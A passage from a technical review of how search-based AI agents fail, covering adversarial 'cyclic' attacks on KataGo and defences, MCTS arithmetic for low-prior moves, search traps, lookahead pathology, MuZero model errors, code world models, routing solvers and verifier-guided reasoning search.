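(Wang and colleagues had put the first attack at 14% of KataGo's training. The lower share here comes from a higher estimate of what KataGo's training cost.)

The attacks on the defended versions took between 1.7 and 3.3 times as much compute as the original attack and won less often. As a share of the victim's training compute, however, the attack on the May 2024 network took no more than the original one, because KataGo had trained for almost twice as long by then. An attacker who already had the earlier adversary needed only another 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network. All these figures are upper limits, and a better attack method could lower them.

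The attacker used against the transformer took 2,632 GPU-days in total to train, nearly five times as many as the transformer itself, so the result does not show that the transformer can be attacked from scratch with little compute. The transformer mainly lacks human robustness, because it loses to a simple trap that an amateur would avoid.

At small search budgets, even the ninth-round victim was easy to attack. The attacker that exploits bamboo joints won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended KataGo. Its progress slowed at higher visit counts, and it stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days.

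By the researchers' third definition, the defended programs are fairly robust against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks, because they soon defeat these attacks when given more search. They are not robust against the strongest cyclic attacks, which take more search to defeat than the 512-visit copy does.

Finding new attacks also took much more compute than defending against them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent training the victims. This is encouraging for a defender who only has to stop known attacks, but one who wants to learn from many attacks also needs the compute to find them, and the researchers ran out after nine rounds. They suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, or for training methods that let a program learn more from each attack.

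### Why are rings so hard to learn?

Wu attributes the miscounting of liberties in rings to the design of convolutional networks combined with a shortage of examples. The network's simple counting method is right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to push it toward a more complicated method that also works for rings. In *Go has been un-solved*, he was more than 70% confident that this combination was the main cause.

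Tseng and colleagues showed that a Go program can have the weakness without a convolutional network, since their transformer has it too. They conclude that convolutions are not the cause. But Ju and colleagues' results suggest that convolutions may still make the problem worse, and a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

The transformer doesn't contradict the other half of Wu's explanation, a shortage of examples, either, because it also trained by self-play without any hand-made ring positions. But a shortage of examples can't easily explain why the ninth-round victim still failed, since nearly a fifth of its games in the defence rounds were against attackers that build rings. Those rounds may have been too short for the network to replace a method it had used for so long. The victims trained for 282 GPU-days in total, after 21,681 GPU-days of KataGo's normal training.

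The researchers mainly suspect self-play and its lack of varied opponents. Ju and colleagues' experiment is evidence against self-play being the only cause, though they did not design it to test this. Their convolutional network was trained on a million games between strong human players and never played against itself, yet it also misjudged rings with high confidence. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the errors under both kinds of training.

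A better test would be to train a strong Go program against many different opponents, then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest two existing methods for the training. PSRO builds a population of different strategies. The method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, is meant to find a strategy no opponent can exploit.

The remaining possibility is that deep learning in general is poor at extracting a rule like this one from examples. The nine rounds support this, because the victims learned to handle one kind of ring after another without learning what the rings had in common. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, Wu cautions against reading much into the particular ring that an attacker settles on. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided, so a huge number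 of different fights are possible. If a network has to learn each kind separately, training it on the latest attack will always leave others that work. This explanation is hard to test in Go, because every superhuman program uses a neural network.

The most plausible current explanation is that rings are too rare in normal training for networks to learn the right rule, and that adding a limited number of examples teaches them particular shapes instead. Convolutions and self-play may each contribute, but neither seems to be the whole cause.

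### KataGo since 2024

In May 2024, KataGo's developers began to release stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. According to an update of 15 September 2026 on the website of KataGo's public training run, training with new transformer models is "fast and healthy", but the models are probably not yet as strong as they should be.

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the published evidence on attacks is more than two years behind the program. Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against the new transformers. The results for Tseng and colleagues' transformer are a reason to expect that the weakness persists, but that network was much weaker than KataGo and never trained on ring positions. If KataGo's training still includes those positions, its new networks combine two of the three defences,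 and nobody has reported how well that combination resists attack.

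## When does more search correct a wrong network?

Some attacks on Go programs stop working when the program searches a few thousand more positions, while the cyclic attack still wins most games against a program using 10 million visits. This difference depends largely on which part of the network's guidance is wrong. The network may give the right move such a low prior that the search hardly looks at it. It may misjudge nearly every position that follows a move, so searching more of them only confirms the mistake. Or it may judge positions reasonably well as far as the search reaches, but the deciding move lies deeper. More search eventually helps in all these cases, but the amount needed varies enormously.

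### How long a low prior can hide a winning move

The selection formula, PUCT, determines how long a neglected move has to wait. Suppose the network favours a move with a prior of 0.9, and the search gives that move a steady value of 0.6. Another move wins by force but has a prior P of only 0.01. Unvisited moves count as 0, the exploration constant is 1.5, and every visit so far has gone to the favoured move. The search first tries the winning move after n visits, when

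$$1.5\,P\sqrt{n}\;>\;0.6+1.5\times 0.9\times\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

This happens after about 1,800 visits. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 160,000. By then the favoured move's exploration bonus is tiny, so the number of visits needed is close to (0.4/P)², where P is the prior, and a prior ten times smaller requires almost a hundred times as many visits.

One visit is enough only if the network evaluates the resulting position as won. If it returns a value of 0, the move gets its second visit after about 6,800 visits in total. A search of a million visits gives the move only 24, too few to find a win that requires several precise moves. Something similar probably happened in the Nim position where the winning move got about nine visits out of 4 million.

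The same arithmetic applies throughout the tree. If the opponent's best reply has a prior of 0.01 and the opponent's other options look equally attractive, the position before the reply must itself receive about 1,800 visits before the search tries that reply.

### Why averaging delays a correction

Now suppose the search has been following a move that looks excellent but loses. Positions where the network is wrong return +0.9, and positions where the search has seen the refutation return −1. If a share f of the visits is correct, the move's mean turns negative only when

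$$0.9(1-f)-f<0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f>\frac{0.9}{1.9}\approx 47\%$$

Visits from before the discovery count towards this average too. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, worked out how long the recovery takes. If a move has n visits with a mean of q, and every further visit returns 1, the mean reaches a target τ after

$$n\,\frac{\tau-q}{1-\tau}$$

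more visits. From the opponent's side, the wrong positions above return −0.9 and the refutation returns 1. After 10,000 wrong visits, the search therefore needs 9,000 correct ones to bring the mean to zero. If only half of the later visits are correct, it needs 180,000.

The search can switch away from a bad move sooner if there is a decent alternative. If another move is worth 0.5, about 2,700 correct visits bring the bad move down to the same value (ignoring exploration bonuses). But AlphaZero plays the most-visited move, so the alternative then needs another 12,700 visits to overtake it. A search of 20,000 visits would therefore still play the losing move, even though it would find the refutation about halfway through.

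All this assumes that the search reaches positions the network evaluates correctly. Until the search reaches one, or reaches the end of the game, f stays at zero. On larger Nim boards, where the value network does no better than guessing, *Impartial Games* found that search helps mainly near the end of the game. Rings in Go cause a similar problem, because KataGo's evaluation often doesn't drop sharply until one move before the capture.

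Minimax avoids the delay because a single refutation changes the evaluation of the whole line. But a single wrong evaluation can change it too, and Ramanujan and colleagues warn that plain minimax backups tend to be brittle. *On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax* (2025) describes a compromise called best-first minimax. It extends one promising line at a time, as Monte Carlo tree search does, but picks the line by minimax estimates.

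Some evidence suggests that the benefits of averaging outweigh its drawbacks. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, compared 16 search methods on 17 games, using the same trained networks for all of them. The method that passes the best value up the search tree, instead of the mean, had the lowest rating.

### Search traps

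Even a network with sensible priors can make the search miss a quick loss. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a *search trap* if a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. The trap's level indicates the depth of the win. A minimax search one ply deeper than the level is certain to find the win.

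Traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers expected such traps to be very rare in Go, where territory usually decides the result and games seldom end abruptly.

One experiment tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search that has no policy network, and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. UCT detected level-3 traps, which are moves that let the opponent force a win within three plies. In a position with a level-5 trap, however, it valued the trap move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, although the trap move's true value was −1. Even when the search started inside the trap, UCT usually failed to detect it with ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. The search was concentrated at the wrong depth. With a level-7 trap, nearly 95% of UCT's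 visits went to positions more than seven plies deep, beyond the point where the opponent could already have won.

A better evaluation did not solve the problem. In the 2012 paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random games with GNU Chess's evaluation function. With 50,000 iterations per move, the resulting player was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same function.

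These experiments predate neural networks in tree search, so they do not show how often AlphaZero-style programs fall into traps. A policy network can make a trap harmless by pointing the search straight to the winning reply, so the danger remains mainly where the network misses that reply. The game matters too. Ramanujan and Selman report in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* that UCT and minimax both play Mancala well.

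Search time grows quickly with depth in two-player games because the search must find an answer to every reply. On artificial game trees with two moves per position, Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT's search time grew by a factor of about 2.37 for every two plies of depth. A critical move ten plies deeper therefore took about 75 times as long to find. In a single-player task, the search can settle on one good line, but in a two-player game the opponent keeps switching to another reply.

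Misleading early samples also slowed the search. In some of these trees, the right move led to a simple win, while the wrong move looked better on average but had a refutation deep in the tree. UCT needed about 560 iterations when its first samples happened to favour the right move, and about 3,800 when they favoured the wrong one. The difference almost disappeared when the win itself was deep, because UCT then needed about 30,000 iterations to find it either way.

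### The chess puzzle that Leela missed

Plaskett's Puzzle is an endgame study, composed in 1970, that became famous when several grandmasters failed to solve it at a tournament in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with a knight check on f6 and later lets Black capture that knight, although White is already behind in material. In the corrected version, this line forces mate in 15 moves.

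Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave this version to Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish 14. After 60 million nodes, Leela still put White's chance of winning with the correct first move at 4.9%. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different knight move, which captures a pawn on e3, and 7.4% on the winning one. (The published list of Leela's five best moves omits the capture on e3, so the reported figures don't fit together perfectly.)

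The main difficulty was that White's position looks hopeless until the search finds the mate. The prior mattered less. Leela's policy gave the winning move 7.4% and the capture 15.8%, so the search would have tried both almost immediately.

When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million nodes. In its failed search, it had spent about 4.4 million nodes on that move. At the same rate, it would have spent 5.5 million on the move after about 74 million nodes in total, so it may have been fairly close to the solution. This estimate is rough because a search inside a larger tree can take a different course.

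Stockfish solved the puzzle after about 1.9 billion nodes, which took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. It uses *alpha-beta* search, a form of minimax that skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative. Stockfish searches less deeply into moves that seem poor, which probably delayed it here, but it searches them further as the overall depth increases, even if they still look bad. When it finds a forced mate, the new result replaces the old evaluation instead of being averaged with it.

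Maharaj and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for the different hardware, Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. But they chose a single, famously deceptive puzzle, and both engines date from 2021. Leela was also much more efficient from the position after the first move, where Stockfish needed about 500 million nodes. The puzzle shows that a selective search can fail badly on an exceptional position, but not that alpha-beta search is better in general.

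Playing the right move for the agent and then searching from the new position can also help diagnose a failure. If a small search finds the win, the network's low prior on that move was probably to blame. If only a large search finds it, the win lies too deep for a small one. If even a very large search fails, the network's values throughout the subtree are probably wrong.

### When more search makes the choice worse

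Researchers discovered in the 1980s that searching deeper with minimax can lead to worse decisions in certain artificial games, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that it can happen in UCT too.

Every position in their artificial games is either won or lost. In a won position, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a rate of 1, only one move wins. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate the rate in real chess positions and found that it was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of them.

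The experiment ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 iterations on 500 generated games for each combination of settings. UCT's evaluations were drawn at random from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse choices under every combination of the other settings. At 0.9, the problem was greatest when positions had many moves and the search explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax had the same problem at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

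Averaging can cause this effect even if every evaluation is correct. Suppose the critical rate is 1 and there are two moves in each position. These are the shares of positions that are won for the player at the root:

| Plies below the root | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 69% | 66% |

The difference between the two moves shrinks to a quarter of its size every two plies, so they soon become hard to tell apart in a search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results.

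For 1,000 nodes, the formal proof requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, thousands of times the usual size. In the experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values, but only in artificial games. AlphaZero's search concentrates on a few moves, which should protect it from this particular mechanism. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications, and they recommend plotting an agent's performance against its search budget before relying on the agent.

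Li, Schultz and colleagues had a language model write evaluation functions and search rules for Othello in five separate runs, then tested the resulting agents against the weakest setting of the Othello engine Egaroucid. As the number of simulations rose from 100 to 1,600, one agent's score rose from 31.5% to 86.1%, while another's fell from 36.5% to zero. The researchers attribute the drop to the second agent's evaluation function, which gave so many positions values close to a certain win or loss that the search could no longer tell good moves from bad. These agents used explicit formulas instead of neural networks, but a network whose values are nearly all at one extreme could cause the same problem.

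### Search budgets in the other studies

These figures come from the experiments on endgames, consistency, changed layouts and attacks:

| Test | Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, four-piece endgames | Mistakes | 0.23% (no search) | 0.0035% (400) |
| Leela, before and after its recommended move | Evaluation changes by over 0.25 | 11.2% (1) | 0.03% (3,200) |
| AlphaZero, Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, all layouts | Games won | 28.4% (100) | 74.3% (1,000) |
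| KataGo, up to two added stones | Games with a successful policy attack | 100% (25) | 68% (50) |
| Ninth-round KataGo, bamboo-joint attack | Attacker's wins | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |
| KataGo, cyclic attack | Attacker's wins | 97.3% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |

In the last two rows, eight times as much search almost stopped the bamboo-joint attack, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the original cyclic attack with more than 2,000 times as much. The budgets are too different for a direct comparison. In the endgames, the search can often reach a decisive result within a few moves, whereas most of the extra visits in the cyclic attack probably return the same wrong value.

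The averages can also hide cases where more search made little or no difference, such as the first changed layout in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe and the mazes where both gaps had moved.

### Can a different search overcome the network's mistakes?

The simplest remedy for a low prior is the *root noise* that AlphaGo Zero used in self-play. If noise makes up a quarter of each prior and there are 30 legal moves, an average share of the noise would raise a prior of 0.001 to about 0.009. In the earlier example, the search would then try the winning move after about 2,100 visits instead of 160,000. But with AlphaZero's settings for chess, the noise is very uneven, and about half the moves get less than a quarter of the average share. If the winning move were one of these, the search would need 20,000 visits or more to try it. Root noise also doesn't raise the prior of a neglected reply later in the line.

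Changing the default value of unvisited moves affects the whole tree. Suppose an unvisited move starts at the parent position's mean minus 0.2 instead of at 0. In the example with a prior of 0.01, the search then tries the winning move after about 330 visits instead of 1,800. The same change is harmful when the agent is losing. If the favoured move is worth −0.6, the search tries the neglected move after only 3 visits with a default of 0, but after about 330 with the new default.

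A third possibility is to guarantee every move a minimum prior. One of the search methods in Li, Schultz and colleagues' study mixes 85% of the network's prior with 15% spread evenly over all legal moves, at every position in the tree. With 30 moves, this raises a prior of 0.001 to almost 0.006 and would shorten the wait in the example from 160,000 visits to about 4,900. But the search also spends more visits on moves that the network correctly gave low priors.

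*Uncertainty-aware* methods direct more of the search to moves whose results vary. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, derives two such versions of tree search. One of them scores each move by

$$q_a+c_1\,P_a\,\hat\sigma_a\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}+c_2\,P_a\,\frac{\log N}{1+n_a}$$

where q_a is the move's mean value, P_a its prior, n_a its visit count, and σ̂_a the standard deviation of the values returned so far. N is the total number of visits, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The new methods matched or beat their standard counterparts on a range of benchmarks at no extra computational cost.

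They are unlikely to help much when the network is overconfident, though. The prior multiplies both exploration terms, so a prior near zero still suppresses a move. Also, the variance measures how much the returned values differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. If a network gives every position in a subtree the same wrong value, the variance is close to zero and does not reveal the error.

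Li, Schultz and colleagues make the boldest claim for new search methods, stating that theirs can "reliably escape neural blind spots", positions where a network gives a decisive move almost no prior probability. They credit noise added at the root of the search and a changed default for unvisited moves. They developed the search code on 50 games using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and automatic tests select the best. In five independent runs, the resulting methods ranked above most of the 15 established ones.

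This claim appears to be untested. The evidence is a tournament on 17 games with trained networks, in which the new methods ranked above standard PUCT in 52.9% of games, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The researchers describe this as parity. The tournament measures average strength and does not single out positions where a network gave the right move a very low prior. The networks were also small. In chess, search with one of them scored at most 0.2% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures in superhuman agents.

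The formula for the default gives another reason for doubt, because the changed default makes the search slower to find a winning move with a very low prior. In the method that the paper analyses most closely, values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1, and an unvisited move with a prior near zero starts at about 0.4, slightly worse than a draw. This starting value falls towards 0 as the position's visit count grows. In a position with 30 legal moves, the favoured move might be worth 0.8 and have a prior of 0.9, while the winning move has a prior of 0.01. Below the root, the search would then first try the winning move after about 2,900 visits, compared with about 580 if unvisited moves counted as draws.

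At the root, the noise probably compensates for this. The published code draws new noise for every simulation, so a neglected move gets many chances early in the search. In the games with networks, removing the changed default also lowered the method's average win rate against the 15 established methods from 78.0% to 72.2%, though it raised the win rate in the other three groups of games. The default may well be useful on average, but testing the claim would require counting the visits each method takes to find the winning move in positions with known answers, where the network gives that move almost no prior probability.

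## Do the findings hold for learned models and for tasks outside games?

AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela search with the correct rules, so any simulation that reaches the end of a game returns the true result. Many other agents have no such guarantee. MuZero searches a model it learned from experience, and a language model working through a mathematics problem may rely on a second network to score its steps. More search can lead these agents to a worse choice, because it gives them more chances to find an option that the learned model or second network scores too highly.

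### A two-action example

MuZero's model also predicts the rewards, so if it overstates the return of an action, no amount of search will reveal the mistake. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each simulation returns whatever the model predicts:

| Action | True return | Model's prediction | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

With an exploration constant of 1.25, the search first tries B after 128 simulations. B then has a higher estimated value than A and receives every simulation until it has more visits than A, at about 257 simulations in total. An agent with 100 simulations therefore plays A and earns 0.6, while one with 400 plays B and earns 0.2. With the correct rules, the search would find B's true return and go back to A.

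MuZero searches again after each real step, so it can correct mistakes about the distant future before acting on them, but not mistakes about the action it is about to take.

### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors for 30 agents trained on Cart-pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, it compared the discounted rewards the actions actually earn with those the model predicts.

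The predictions were very accurate over short sequences, but the error grew with length, even for actions that MuZero would choose. The researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart-pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because the search cannot identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

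In a second experiment, He et al. had the agents plan with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the trained prior or a uniform one. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model so that the results would depend mainly on the model. With a uniform prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart-pole, but much less well than planning with the true model. With the trained prior, planning with the learned model beat the policy alone by a limited margin in Cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but did not beat it in Breakout.

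The prior seems to help by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart-pole, He and colleagues confirmed that simulations guided by the prior had smaller errors than those guided by a uniform one. Guaranteeing every move a minimum prior, which can help AlphaZero find a hidden winning move, would therefore also send MuZero's search into the least reliable parts of its model.

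The experiment probably understates what planning adds to the full agent. With its value network in place, MuZero did substantially better with planning than without it in all three tasks. The environments did not change, so the results show what happens when the agent considers unfamiliar actions, but not what happens when the task changes.

### Unseen levels and unseen tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues tested MuZero on changed tasks. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate any number of levels. They trained each agent on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then measured its score on new levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Their baseline was a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action directly and does not plan. It shared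 MuZero's code and network design.

| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future internal states | 0.64 |

The second agent learns a model but never plans with it, yet it achieves about two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over plain Q-learning. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training the network to predict the future. Planning accounts for at most the remaining 0.05, and the comparison does not separate planning's effect on training from its effect during play.

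The last two rows suggest that the accuracy of the model matters too. The researchers decoded MuZero's predictions into images for the game Chaser. These images showed the character's position clearly for the current frame, but no longer did so for predictions five steps ahead. The version trained to reconstruct images kept track of the position. Training to reconstruct images helped much less when the agents had only 10 levels to learn from, so it did not replace variety in the training data.

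MuZero did much worse when the goal changed. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. Q-learning's success rates were 85.2% and 6.8%. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at the training tasks and 17.7% at new ones. Adding image reconstruction to this training made little difference.

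These low scores arise partly because the agent has to discover what the new task rewards, which it would have to do even if it predicted the arm's movements perfectly. After another 10 million frames on the new tasks, the agent that had started with ten tasks reached 94.1%. Anand and colleagues also suspect that the model represents mainly what mattered in the original tasks, because it learns only to predict rewards, values and actions. Most of their results are medians of three training runs, so small differences between agents are uncertain.

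### Rules written as code

An agent can use a *code world model* instead of learning a model from experience. A code world model is a program that a language model writes from a description of the game, and an ordinary tree search uses it to plan.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five randomly played games of each. Gemini rewrote its program until it reproduced every recorded move or ran out of attempts. The researchers measured accuracy on 10,000 new transitions, meaning moves together with the positions they lead to. They also played 200 games against the same kind of search using the true rules, with 1,000 simulations per move on both sides:

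| Game | Correct transitions | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 100% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 0% |
| 6×6 noughts and crosses | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 5×5 chess variant | 100% | 33.5% | 30% | 36.5% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% |

The noughts-and-crosses agent also had an evaluation function written by Gemini, which may explain its lead. In backgammon, the program was wrong about fewer than one transition in a thousand, yet the agent lost almost every game. This contradicts the paper's claim that neither side clearly won in any of these games. The paper does not explain the losses, so they may have a cause other than the few wrong transitions.

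Gin rummy has more complicated rules, and the program got only about 75% of its transitions right. Against an opponent that searched with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its games by crashing or attempting an illegal move. Lehrach and colleagues also report that their agents beat Gemini when it chose its own moves, but this is weaker evidence of good planning because Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of the 200 games of the chess variant.

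Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how a nearly perfect program can still play badly. The experiment added a rule to the 5×5 chess variant. If neither side has won after 100 plies, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A test on random games may therefore miss it. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that it decides none of N test games is

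$$(1-r)^N$$

For this rule, the chance is 36% with 40 test games and under 1% with 200. For a rule that decides one random game in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 test games to reduce the chance to 5%.

To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that left out the rule. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions that the search visited, but it scored 40.4% against search with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both agents had the full rules. Each of these scores comes from 2,400 games. When a language model wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted this one, 9 passed the test, and those scored 34.5%. Showing the language model more examples of the missing rule did not lead it to infer the rule, but describing the rule in the instructions raised the score to 47.1%.

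This experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. The game was designed to have the problem, and none of the six rules tried earlier was both rare in random play and important in good play. Where the remedy applies, it requires only a small change to the test. In another game built for the paper, Aguilar Martín replaced one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner, and the test then detected an error it had missed. Testers should therefore check a model on the states that good play reaches.

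### Routes with more stops, or differently placed ones

Planning delivery routes is a useful comparison because the rules are simple and a computer can measure a route exactly. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. In the vehicle routing problem, several vehicles with limited capacity must serve a set of customers. Learned solvers use a neural network to choose the next stop or suggest promising links between stops, and some add sampling or tree search. Their usual metric is the *gap*, the percentage by which their routes are longer than a reference solver's routes or the best known routes.

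*MixRoute* (2026) compares solvers trained on cities spread evenly at random, with the conventional solver LKH3 as the reference. It tests them on nine other arrangements, including stripes and a beta distribution, which places cities unevenly. Three of the solvers had these gaps on the travelling salesman problem:

| Solver | Even spread | Beta | Stripes | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
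| LEHD | 0.57% | 5.71% | 5.03% | 1.71% |
| ELG | 0.66% | 1.03% | 1.70% | 1.11% |
| INViT | 3.80% | 4.15% | 5.36% | 4.33% |

LEHD is the best of the three on the arrangement it trained on, and its gap stays below 1% on six of the nine others. But on two of the nine, its gap is nine or ten times as large as on the training arrangement. Someone who tested only evenly spread cities would choose LEHD over ELG, although ELG is better on average and much more consistent. Training on several arrangements helps. *MixRoute*'s own solver, which is trained this way, has the lowest average gap of the learned solvers.

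Older solvers can do much worse. On vehicle routing, *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that the gap of AM, a solver from 2019, rose from 21.9% with evenly spread customers to 74.6% with clustered ones, while LEHD's gap rose from 3.3% to 6.7%.

Changing the problem size also hurts performance. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) tests a solver trained on problems with 100 customers on a standard set of 100 larger problems. The gap to the best known solutions was 3.7% on problems with fewer than 251 customers and 8.2% on the largest ones. The locations and demands in these problems also differ from those in training, so size may not explain the whole increase.

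*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that its solver, trained on problems with 1,000 customers, matched the reference solutions on problems with 10,000 and beat them when it drew more samples. The other learned solvers in the comparison did much worse. Drawing more samples is safe here because the solver can measure every complete route and keep the shortest. Errors in the network may stop it from finding a good route, but they don't affect the measured lengths.

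In their *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), Ba, Lin and colleagues tested representative solvers on problems unlike those in training, and many did worse than simple rules such as always driving to the nearest unvisited stop. A solver whose gap grows only slightly on such problems may therefore still be a poor choice compared with a simple rule.

Tree search makes it harder to tell how much the network contributes. *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances* (2020) used a small network to rate the links between cities, and these ratings guided a tree search. The gap was 4.4% with 10,000 cities. The search did far worse when every link had the same rating, but that is a weak baseline, since even a crude rule would favour links between nearby cities. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) argues that researchers had given too little attention to the search settings,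 and it compares learned ratings with a simple alternative. Many routing solvers use no tree search, so their failures are mainly evidence about learned guidance.

### Reasoning guided by a learned verifier

Language models can solve mathematics problems with a search that partly resembles AlphaZero's. In *beam search*, the model writes several possible next steps, a second network called a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program continues only the highest-scoring few. Unlike a routing solver, the program usually has no exact way to compare the finished answers.

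Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this method on the MATH benchmark, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. To create a shift, they left one level out of the training of both the language model and the verifier, then tested on that level. Their baseline was to write the same number of complete solutions independently, without a verifier. The metric was *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. With a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, much like a value network, beam search compared with the baseline as follows:

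| Test problems | Difference with 1 solution | Difference with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, included in training | +17.7 points | −19.3 points |
| Level 4, left out | +14.1 points | −25.8 points |
| Level 5, included in training | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

The verifier improved results when the program wrote a single solution but worsened them when it wrote 32, and the loss was greater on the levels left out of training. In more than 80% of the failed searches on those levels, the verifier at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. With a second type of verifier, which judges whether each step is correct, the loss at 32 solutions was only one or two points greater on the left-out levels.

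However, coverage favours the baseline because it counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is right, even if nobody can tell which one. These results therefore do not show that independent solutions would give a user better final answers.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) instead measured the accuracy of the final answer on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, without introducing a shift. Their baseline was a single solution without selection, and their widest search compared up to 16 candidates at each step. They tested scoring candidates with a trained verifier and, separately, by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the language model that wrote it.

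| Language model | Change in accuracy, perplexity | Change in accuracy, trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The trained verifier did not become harmful at any width tested, and it still helped at the greatest. The losses with perplexity are uncertain. Both are less than two standard errors from zero, based on the published standard errors and assuming that the two scores in each comparison are independent.

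The paper's theory explains why a wider search might select more errors. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and every score contains random noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, so does the chance that a wrong candidate gets a flattering score. The best wrong candidate will typically outscore the correct one when n exceeds roughly

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

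This limit is about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if it is three times σ. Dalal and colleagues conclude that search beyond it does worse than no search, but their assumptions do not imply this. A random choice among the n candidates is correct one time in n, and choosing by score is correct more often, because the noise affects all candidates equally and the correct one has a higher score before noise is added. For search to do real harm, the scorer has to consistently overrate certain wrong steps, as KataGo's network does with rings.

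Both studies used language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, released by 2024. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages may not apply to systems in use today.

### What an exact checker changes

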